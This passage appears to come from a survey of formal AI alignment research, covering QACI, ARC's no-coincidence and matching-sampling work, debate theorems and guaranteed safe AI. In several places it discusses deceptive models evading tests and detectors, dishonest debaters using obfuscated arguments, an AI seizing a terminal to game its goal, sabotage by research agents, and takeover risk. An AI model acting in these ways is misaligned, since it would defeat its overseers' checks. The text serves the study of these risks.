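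2. In each, look for the question file, using one program that separates the file from the rest of the world and another that puts the world back together with a different file in its place.
3. Insert a new question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.
4. Follow the altered world forward until an answer appears, and read the answer as a piece of mathematics that scores each action.
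5. Combine the scores from all the universes and all the places where the file might be.

No real computer could carry this out exactly, so the AI has to guess which action would score well. The person's answer can call for further imaginary questions and answers, which would give them far longer to think than the original event did.

Leake and Persson leave several parts for later. The AI might mistake a forged answer for the real one, so each answer carries a signature that people can compute but the AI cannot. They suggest computing the signature on a quantum computer and keeping the AI on ordinary machines, but they do not yet have a signature function that meets all their conditions. They also assume somebody can build an AI that tries to find high-scoring actions, and describe the resulting scores as "hopefully, good".

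*Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* counts a goal as successful if a mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions when given it. "Desirable" has no definition, so no one could prove that QACI, Orthogonal's proposed goal, meets this standard. When Orthogonal announced its founding, it expected significant progress within "months to years". Its research index, *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, covers the formal goal, the problem of finding files and how such an AI would run over time, but apparently no finished design.

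### Worley's "Formal Alignment"

Gordon Worley's sequence of posts *Formal Alignment* aims to state alignment precisely enough for mathematics to verify whether a proposed method would achieve it. Worley begins with a person H and an AI system A that choose from the same options. For every pair of options x and y, the first definition requires that

if U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y), then U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y)

Worley wants the AI to follow the person's preferences and to be free to have its own when the person has none, but the formula doesn't allow that freedom. If the person is indifferent between x and y, the condition applies in both directions, so the AI has to be indifferent as well. An AI that is indifferent between all options also counts as aligned, because its utilities are all equal. Replacing both ≤ signs with < would fix these two problems. Unless the options included gambles, the revised formula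 would still allow the AI to take gambles that the person would refuse, because two agents can rank three outcomes in the same order but disagree about how much worse the worst one is.

Worley abandons this definition because people's preferences may be too inconsistent to fit a utility function, and because two minds may understand the same options differently. The final definition therefore uses the AI's model of the person and the person's model of the AI. The AI must prefer what the person prefers according to its model, and the person must understand the AI well enough to know that it does. Neither condition is enough alone, because the AI could have a poor model of the person or mislead the person about itself.

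The final definition is broader but less precise. In it, Worley treats options as thoughts and assumes any truly general AI will be conscious. The definition also requires a way to combine the thoughts of all humanity, which Worley expects to be about as hard as answering many basic questions of ethics. It is still described as "developing" in the introduction to the sequence.

### Whether formulae can capture human values

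Many people doubt that anyone could write human values as a formula. One reader of *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* argued that no equation specifies how a rescue robot should save somebody from a burning house. Another said their own moral judgement relied on recognising fuzzy patterns that no simple formula could reproduce, so they saw no reason to expect one to work for an AI.

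A defender of QACI replied in the same discussion that its goal points to data a person produced and leaves the values to that person, so it contains no formula for them. On this view, Soares's diamond task is harder than QACI's, because a long enough string of data stays the same when the AI revises its physics. If the people answering the questions wanted diamonds, QACI would produce diamonds. Similarly, a will can name an executor and leave decisions to their judgement without describing their moral views.

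This answers the objection as the readers put it, but the formula still has to pick out the right person. If designers define the person as whoever uses a certain terminal, the AI can satisfy the definition by taking over the terminal. QACI's signatures are meant to prevent such tricks, but nobody has shown that they would. Language models offer another way to refer to a person's wishes. They have learned from human writing what phrases such as "what this user wants" usually mean, and often interpret them well. But that understanding has no exact definition that a proof could use, and further training might change it.

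The person also has to be a good judge. In the off-switch game, they must know whether the action is good, and eliciting latent knowledge is difficult because they may not know this. A well-informed person may still be a bad judge. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target, and mention sociopaths and sadists. A formal pointer to a cruel person's judgement would produce a cruel AI even if the pointer worked perfectly.

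Pointing to many people brings further problems. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, note that theorems from voting theory apply when one robot serves people who want different things, so some of them may gain by misleading the robot about their preferences. In the game they study, people reveal their preferences by making choices that affect them, so to mislead the robot they must make choices that are worse for themselves. The paper examines how far this discourages dishonesty.

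The pointer is a good reply to the claim that formal methods must begin with a complete list of human values. It makes a precise definition of alignment more likely, but the definition would be adequate only if the AI could find the right people and those people judged well.

| Attempt | Precision | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | Precise once somebody specifies how behaviour reveals goals | Depends on whether that specification fits real people |
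| Shutdown button | Precise except for what counts as shutting down | Covers one part of alignment; the compensating payment leaves the button unprotected |
| Thornley's approach | Precise | Covers shutdown only, and may make agents less useful |
| Kosoy's agenda | Regret is precise; the method for learning values is still a proposal | Depends on identifying the right user and values |
| QACI | Mostly precise, with some parts only assumed | Depends on finding the right person and on their answers |
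| Worley's definitions | The first is precise, the last is not | The first accepts an AI that cares about nothing; the last is meant to cover the whole problem |

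## The conjectures the Alignment Research Center has stated, and what they leave out

Since its work on eliciting latent knowledge, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on whether every surprising thing a neural network does has an explanation in the network's internal workings. It has not tried to define an aligned AI. Explanations of this kind might let developers predict how a model will behave in situations where nobody has tested it. ARC has stated part of this idea as an exact conjecture about circuits, and a more ambitious part as a principle that still contains one undefined word.

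### Gowers's principle

Mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved it. Timothy Gowers asked why they are so confident, and proposed an informal rule called the no-coincidence principle, under which any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π, there ought to be an explanation, and nobody has seen any sign of one.

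The explanation can be a heuristic argument instead of a proof. A heuristic argument is a reasoned estimate that people revise when someone points out something it missed. For example, suppose a circuit outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1, where each bit is 1 half the time. Each pair is 1 a quarter of the time, so treating the pairs as independent gives an estimate of 1/16. Noticing that both pairs contain x₂ corrects the estimate to 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1.

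### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turns Gowers's rule into a formal statement about reversible circuits. In a reversible circuit, every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so nothing is lost and the whole circuit can run backwards. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. It has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

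- for every C with the property, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

A small case shows why P(C) would be a coincidence. If n = 3, the circuit handles 9 bits, and 2⁶ = 64 of its inputs end in three zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of the 64 corresponding outputs has a 1/8 chance of ending in three zeros. Treating the outputs as independent, the chance that none of them ends in three zeros is (7/8)⁶⁴, or about 0.0002. As n grows, this chance falls roughly as e^(−2ⁿ), and for n = 10 it is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

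Some circuits have the property by design. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end of an input into ones, and the advice string could describe this. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that a short string can describe, even if that structure is far less obvious.

V may make some mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ different inputs to the scrambled part matter, so the chance of having the property rises to about 1/e, or 37 per cent. Many such circuits have the property for no further reason, and V has to accept them all. V must therefore accept a circuit just because its first n bits are unchanged, so it will also accept some similar circuits that lack the property.

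Neyman describes two earlier versions of the conjecture that failed. In the first, the property to be explained was that a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give a constant output, so this property would be unsurprising, and a verifier could ignore the advice and just test a few inputs. In the second, the property was that a circuit with 2n input bits and n output bits never outputs all zeros. Testing a few inputs no longer worked, but random circuits still didn't behave like random functions. Reversible circuits appear to solve both problems, though ARC would revise the statement if somebody found another trick. The problem statements behind Lynch's impossibility proofs needed similar revisions.

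### Why 99 per cent and not 100

A problem is in NP if its yes answers have short certificates, and in coNP if its no answers do. Deciding whether a circuit has the property P is in coNP, because a single input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros shows that the circuit lacks P.

It is also as hard as any problem in coNP. Take an ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit. Build a reversible circuit that receives three strings x, y and z, each of n bits. It leaves all three alone if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z starts as all zeros, it stays that way only if D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has the property exactly when D never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote gives the opposite condition, apparently by mistake.)

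If V never accepted a circuit that lacks the property, its advice strings would be short certificates that a circuit never outputs 1. Every problem in coNP would then have short certificates for its yes answers, so NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Allowing V to be wrong about up to 1 per cent of random circuits makes the claim much weaker.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* examines how much weaker the 99 per cent version of the conjecture is. Under an extra assumption, V could translate each circuit it accepted into another circuit and require advice about that one as well. Each round would remove some of the mistaken acceptances, so the 99 per cent could be raised arbitrarily close to the highest possible figure, though V would take longer with each round. The post expresses a suspicion that the conjecture is false. A commenter who found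 the stronger version plausible said that it would hardly reduce their confidence in ARC's principle, and did not see why the extra assumption should hold.

The same post notes that disproving the conjecture would also prove that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. If the conjecture is true, Neyman expects that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure luck. The conjecture may therefore never be settled, even though it is as precise as P versus NP. Neyman hopes instead that somebody will find a particular verifier that seems to work.

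ARC cares about the answer because a trained neural network is also a kind of coincidence, in that it makes far smaller errors on its training data than a network with random weights would. ARC wants to explain all of that success in a form that a computer can use, even if no person can understand it. Neyman writes that if the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that such explanations exist and change direction.

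### Which random neural networks the question suits

ARC chose random reversible circuits, though they are not much like neural networks, because random networks caused difficulties. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) work out when a random network behaves enough like a random function for the question to make sense.

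Each neuron in a network adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and applies an activation function σ to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two inputs to the network start out uncorrelated. In a very wide network with suitably scaled random weights, the correlation between the totals they produce one layer later is

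(E[σ(z)])² / E[σ(z)²]

where z follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. For ReLU, the average E[σ(z)] is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and the average square is 1/2, so the correlation is 1/π, or about 0.32. It rises to about 0.49 after another layer and 0.60 after a third, and eventually approaches 1. A deep network of this kind gives nearly the same output for every input, so an unusual pattern in its outputs isn't the kind of coincidence ARC wants to explain.

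If the average E[σ(z)] is zero, uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated, and other correlations shrink exponentially with depth unless one input is a multiple of the other. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that a nonlinear activation function behaves this way only if the average is zero. Tanh qualifies because its positive and negative values cancel out. ReLU qualifies if one subtracts 1/√(2π) from it, as the paper states. The standard sigmoid does not qualify, because its average is 1/2. In his blog post about the result, Aaronson mistakenly gives the ReLU constant as 1/√π and says that the sigmoid qualifies.

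The theorem relies on an approximation for very wide networks, and the width may have to grow exponentially with the depth. It also establishes less independence between outputs than researchers have proved for random reversible circuits.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, each either 1 or −1, and n outputs. The surprising property is that no input makes every output negative. These sizes seem to be a mistake. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37 per cent of networks have none, so no verifier could accept all of these while rejecting 99 per cent of random networks. In his blog post, Aaronson instead gives the network 2n input bits and n outputs, which reduces the chance that a random network has the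 property to about e^(−2ⁿ), as for ARC's circuits.

The paper takes no position on whether its conjecture is true, but Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that when a random network has such an unlikely property, it may usually have it for "some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". He still likes the question because either answer would show something new about how far people can hope to understand the inner workings of neural networks.

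### The matching sampling principle

Even if ARC's conjecture is true, it guarantees only that explanations exist, and ARC still needs to find and use them. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) describes the more practical goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as well as by running it on random inputs.

Suppose an automated detector classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. Someone would need to test the model on about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see a catastrophe. But if the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, three million tests are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Developers could then train the model to reduce this probability without seeing a catastrophe.

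The matching sampling principle is ARC's claim that something like this is always possible. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the outputs. For ε = 0.01, that takes 10,000 runs. ARC's first attempt at the principle was that every network architecture has an estimator, and every network with that architecture has an explanation about as short as its list of weights, such that the estimator:

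1. takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network;
2. has a squared error no larger than ε² times the variance;
3. is mechanistic, meaning roughly that it works out its answer from the network's structure.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, c, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over random values of c. The explanation must be the same for every c, so writing down one answer no longer helps.

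ARC aims only to match sampling because some facts about a network have no explanation. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits but its output depends only on the first ten, and by chance it outputs 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 ways to set them. An explanation can include which ten bits matter, but the estimator still has to check all 1,024 settings. If it has time for only half of them, it will do slightly better than sampling. Trained networks should have much more structure than this circuit, so ARC expects that a method that never does worse than sampling will do far better on them.

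A further version requires that people can find the explanation. A second program would follow the network's training and build the explanation as it went, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why ARC thinks the program must follow the training. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what it does. Nobody could explain a network scrambled in this way from its finished weights, but a program that had followed the training might have recorded how the network's structure arose.

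### Counting prime factors

Winer contrasts sampling with mechanistic estimation by asking what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. If we score each number +1 for an even number of prime factors and −1 for an odd number, the question becomes what the average score is.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors, so the scores add up to 40. Dividing by 1,000 gives a sample average of 0.04. Using that as the estimate for all the numbers assumes that the other billion or so resemble the ones checked.

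A mechanistic estimator might start by assuming that the scores average zero and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. After checking the same 1,000 numbers, it would divide 40 by 2³⁰, for an average of about 0.00000004, because the numbers it checked aren't used to predict the rest. If the assumptions were wrong, the estimate could be badly wrong too. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption, and Winer says that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproven. ARC claims that if an assumption like this failed, there would be a reason, and adding that reason to the explanation would correct the estimate.

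The estimator may check numbers selected at random. ARC only forbids treating the behaviour it has examined as representative of the behaviour it hasn't, whether in the whole model or in any part of it. This matters for alignment because a deceptive model could behave well on every input anyone tests. Winer wants to break a model into simple pieces that cannot "conspire" to mislead the people examining it.

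### Passing statistics through a network

ARC's most developed estimator starts with a description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. Suppose a neuron multiplies two independent inputs by 0.6 and 0.8 and adds the results. If each input follows the standard bell curve, the total has mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. After ReLU, its average is about 0.40, as before. If the next neuron doubles this value, its average is about 0.80.

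In deeper layers, the values no longer follow an exact bell curve, and they depend on one another in complicated ways. The estimator therefore keeps a list of statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the values depart from one. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies cumulants as follows to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer.

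1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs, up to some maximum order.
2. Use the weights to calculate the cumulants of the totals in the next layer.
3. Replace the activation function with a polynomial that approximates it well, and use this to estimate the cumulants of the neurons' outputs.
4. Repeat for each layer, then report the average of the final output.

A higher maximum order makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks, but the computation takes longer. The method also needs extra statistics for neurons that appear more than once in the same cumulant. When Wu and colleagues left these out, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

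Wu and colleagues prove that for random networks with a fixed number of layers, a version of the method can reach a small error ε in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the new method is faster once the network is wide enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they also tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons in each layer. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and roughly 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the method did worse than sampling at the highest order they tried. Counting operations also favors the method, because some minor steps took up most of its actual running time.

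The method did especially well on rare events, which matter most for catastrophes. It estimated chances near one in 600,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent, using about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. For events this rare, sampling with the same amount of computation has a larger average squared error than guessing zero, because it usually misses the event and reports zero, but when it does see the event, it overestimates the chance about a hundredfold.

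All these guarantees are for networks with random weights, but the systems that worry people are trained. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stopped being random as training went on. *Competing with sampling* reports progress on networks with two layers of weights, where training changes only the second. Even in these networks, training can make the high-order cumulants large, so the estimator can't safely ignore them.

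ARC has also matched sampling on several problems outside neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods for counting solutions of random logical formulae and estimating permanents of random matrices. ARC and the company AIcrowd have launched a contest to improve the estimates for random MLPs. Winer calls this part of the work "extremely parallelizable", because ARC can give each kind of computation to academics who already know it well. Soares's argument that alignment theory has to proceed in series therefore doesn't apply to all of it.

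### What ARC has not formalised

The matching sampling principle uses the word "mechanistic," which ARC cannot define. Its researchers agree on many examples of what counts, and *Competing with sampling* describes their opinions as strong enough to guide the work. But without a definition, nobody can prove or refute the principle. In the terms used earlier, the no-coincidence conjecture is precise but far from adequate, since even proving it would not by itself make any AI system safer. The matching sampling principle is less precise but closer to what people need.

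Winer also acknowledges that ARC has no complete account of what structure is, how to write it down, or how an estimator should use it. ARC's best guess is that a good explanation works like a compressed description. For example, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, is in principle fully determined by the rules of the games, a learning algorithm and some random numbers. Computing predictions from those few items would take far too long, so ARC might need a series of longer descriptions that run faster. Winer says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing on simple examples.

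The conjectures also leave out real inputs, because no formula describes what people will ask a chatbot. No analysis of a model's weights could show how often people want homework help or relationship advice. Winer thinks ARC can learn such facts by ordinary sampling, because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool people, as training may have done to the model. ARC has spent little time on this problem, though he thinks it now consists of definite technical questions.

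The Alignment Research Center has made less progress on mechanistic anomaly detection, the proposal that links its current research to eliciting latent knowledge. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault. The cameras normally show a diamond because the diamond is there, but if somebody tampers with the cameras, they show one for a different reason. A system that could identify the normal reason could flag the difference even if the pictures looked perfect. Winer reports that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, and writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work.

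He lists anomaly detection as optional, but *Competing with sampling* relies on it. The plan is to estimate how often a detector will classify a model's output as catastrophic. A model cleverer than the detector might fool it, and then even a perfect estimate would leave out the catastrophes the detector missed. ARC's answer to this problem was anomaly detection.

Finally, ARC's plan requires a target to align a model to, in the form of a mathematical function that scores how good the model's outputs are. QACI and the other formal definitions were meant to supply something similar. Winer favours an AI that keeps its user safe and leaves hard questions to the user's future judgement. The AI must actually make things better, without influencing the user into approving of whatever it does. He considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

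### Matolcsi's obstacles

David Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theorist for a little over a year and became sceptical of its agenda. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts written before most of the work on matching sampling, he groups the difficulties under three tasks: finding explanations, using them to detect anomalies, and using them to estimate the chance of rare failures. ARC had adopted the last two partly because, without them, it was unclear when an explanation was good enough.

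In his post on finding explanations, Matolcsi stresses the obstacle of capacity allocation. An explanation of a large model can't cover everything, so the program that builds it has to divide a limited amount of computing power among the model's many behaviours. ARC hoped to score explanations by how well they covered the behaviours that mattered most, and let the program build them piece by piece. Matolcsi thinks that nobody can explain anything interesting without solving this problem, that it seems extremely hard, and that ARC does not know how to solve it.

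The discussion also covered regularities that a model learns from the world, which may have no purely mathematical explanation. One contributor suggested starting with systems that only compute, so that a failure to find explanations could not be blamed on facts about the world. ARC's later work on random networks and circuits largely does this. This approach makes the research easier to judge but postpones capacity allocation, because a random network has no learned behaviours to choose between.

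### Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and gave his reasons in *Returning to ARC*. He sees the agenda as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely right, is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. He argues that people have eventually understood almost every surprising result in computational experiments well enough to predict it, and he expects neural networks to differ only in being much more complicated. The second, which he thinks has a less than even chance of being right, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. If so, the kind of automatic search that trains a model could also explain it.

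He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. Those goals include automatically explaining models trained on real data, and answering questions about them that sampling could not answer. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent, which he considers an excellent result for a small organisation.

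Christiano presents the work as a backup. He guesses a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. A commenter objected that those methods have already failed, since Christiano says that current models are not aligned with what people intend. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that nobody could get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He also said that one of the main arguments against projects like ARC is that existing methods may well be good enough in principle, and developers may fail only by applying them badly. Using them better would then help more than a new theory.

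He also thinks that because ARC is now pursuing specific technical claims, if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. Few people who work on a famous conjecture could expect to find out so soon. In that time, ARC could learn whether its methods extend from random networks to trained ones, but the no-coincidence conjecture could stay open much longer.

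## What proofs about AI systems can and cannot establish

Large neural networks are too complicated to prove much about directly, so ARC looks for explanations that fall short of proof. Other researchers prove theorems about games that developers could train the networks to play. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In it, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who could not have answered the question alone decides who wins.

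### Debate

A board game shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 20 turns, with 30 legal moves available at each turn, so that there are 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, possible lines of play. One debater claims that White can win and plays White, while the other plays Black. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true. The judge only has to check that the 20 moves were legal and see who won.

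Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved a general version of this. A judge limited to polynomial time can answer only questions in P without help, and questions in NP with a certificate from an adviser. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most complexity theorists think it is much larger.

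Debates about ordinary questions work by narrowing the disagreement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a long piece of code and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the coder defends the function step by step. Eventually they disagree only about which version of a library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

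The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without that power, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which contains a mistake that neither side can find. Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes, and the dishonest debater claims that it is prime. Both debaters can quickly test the number and see that the claim is false, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. The dishonest debater divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater has to say which range does, but can only guess. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it arose unplanned in debate experiments.

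Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem in 2024 with doubly efficient debate, in which an honest debater can win without unlimited computing power. The debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, although the judge checks only a little of it. For the code, this would mean documenting how and why every part works. The method also applies to fewer kinds of question than the original game.

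### Prover-estimator debate

In the newer game from Brown-Cohen and his co-authors, the debaters can again narrow the disagreement, but the honest one no longer has to find the mistake. The two players are Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator.

1. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks the subclaim into smaller ones.
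4. Bob estimates these too. If his new estimates conflict with the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference.
5. In the last round, a person judges a small claim directly, and Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's estimate was from the person's answer.

Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, but neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so his estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, he is wrong by about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument that neither player can follow.

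Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average gains from dishonesty and needs only moderately more computing power than hers. They also prove that an honest Alice can win if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

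Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Removing the majority would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being discredited and the majority certainly disappears, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each step could make it certain that the proof contains an error.

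The number of debates needed to distinguish honesty from dishonesty in training grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. Five rounds require about 1,000 debates for the drug and 10 billion for the proof. Alice may therefore lose even when she is right if her only argument is too delicate. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors accept this because the game cannot distinguish such an argument from a false one. They suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for questions with many pieces of uncertain evidence.

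But those questions require a lot of computation from Bob. In the theorem, his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims Alice makes at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about 10¹⁸ for 20. The theorem treats q as a constant, so the factor does not affect how Bob's computation grows for longer questions. In practice, though, it would prevent Alice from presenting 20 studies at once, unless somebody finds a strategy for Bob that needs less computation.

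The theorem also covers only average accuracy. If training reaches the kind of equilibrium it describes, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is now an error level that the trainers choose. With ε = 0.01, she could still get nearly one question in 20 wrong, possibly including the most important ones, which Christiano's worst-case standard would not allow.

An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. The theorem was stated precisely enough to be shown wrong, so Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun were able to find the mistake and correct the definition. They joined the paper as authors.

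### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute sketched one based on debate, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They argue that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest while in use, and that the company can tolerate its remaining errors. A debate theorem supports only the second claim. The others depend on experiments, continued training and how the company uses the agent.

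Even the second claim has gaps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that people may make systematic errors when judging the final claims, and that debaters might hide information in the subclaims they choose. They say the sketch as a whole has "a lot more holes to fill".

Aaronson's more basic objection is that nobody has a mathematical statement of "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". When OpenAI recruited him in 2022, its alignment team was most excited about debate and hoped that famous theorems about proofs would help. One of these, IP = PSPACE, shows that a weak checker can verify any true PSPACE statement by asking a single powerful but untrusted prover random questions. But all such theorems start from a mathematical statement to check. Aaronson asks whether writing that statement isn't "like, 90% of the problem", though he still hopes the theory will be useful.

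The theory of debate partly avoids this objection by leaving some terms undefined and letting the judge ask a person about them. The mathematics treats human judgement as an oracle, which answers small questions in a single step, so nobody needs a formula for niceness. But debate still requires an argument for the right answer that breaks down into small claims people judge correctly. Such an argument is plausible when the question is whether a function returns the right value. Nobody knows how to write one about what a neural network will do in a situation unlike any it has encountered.

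### Guaranteed safe AI

A different approach is to build systems that come with a proof of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, lists three things such a system needs. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification states what must or must not happen, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a certainty or a limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple started the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA to develop tools for this approach.

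Suppose a small neural network controls a pump that fills a 100-litre water tank. Once a minute, the network reads the water level and switches the pump on or off.

- World model: each minute, the pump adds 4 to 6 litres if it is on and nothing if it is off, and people use up to 3 litres.
- Specification: the tank never holds more than 100 litres.
- Verifier: a program checks a proof that the network meets the specification in this model.

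The proof first shows that the network switches the pump off at every level above 94 litres. For a small network, a program can do this by calculating limits on the network's output over the range from 94 to 100. It then follows from the world model that a minute of pumping can raise the level to at most 100 if it starts at 94 or below, and that the level cannot rise if it starts above 94. A tank that starts with no more than 100 litres therefore never overflows.

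A network that never switched the pump on would also meet this specification, but the tank would run dry. The designers could also require that the tank never be empty. The proof would then also have to show that the network switches the pump on at low levels, where the pump adds at least 4 litres a minute and people use at most 3.

### Proofs about a model

A proof can show what follows from a model of the world, but it cannot show that the model is right. Even if every step is correct in a proof that a tank will not overflow, the tank may overflow if somebody leaves a hose running into it and the world model does not include the hose. Critics of guaranteed safe AI make the same objection about advanced systems.

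*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges this limit by defining guaranteed safety only "with respect to the world model". It calls for a model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. For instance, if the level sensor could be wrong by up to 2 litres, the network could switch the pump off at any reading above 92. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to the specification, such as the colour of the tank.

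A proof can also account for some faults by assigning them probabilities. Suppose the pump has a one-in-a-million chance each minute of sticking in the on position. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of the pump sticking within a year is about 41 per cent. With a pump a thousand times more reliable, it is about 0.05 per cent. Such a proof gives people a list of assumptions they can test one at a time, which a network's record of good behaviour does not.

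These replies work well for a water tank, but an AI that does research or gives advice affects people, whose reactions are much harder to model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the models this approach needs as still "challenging to construct". The specification is also difficult, because "no serious harm to people" is harder to define than "no more than 100 litres" and is again open to Aaronson's objection.

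*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes how developers could avoid proving things about a large network by extracting some of what it has learned and rewriting that as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. This would work for only some skills. A physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can usually write a program to do it, but could not write down exactly how they recognise their mother.

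### Rice's theorem

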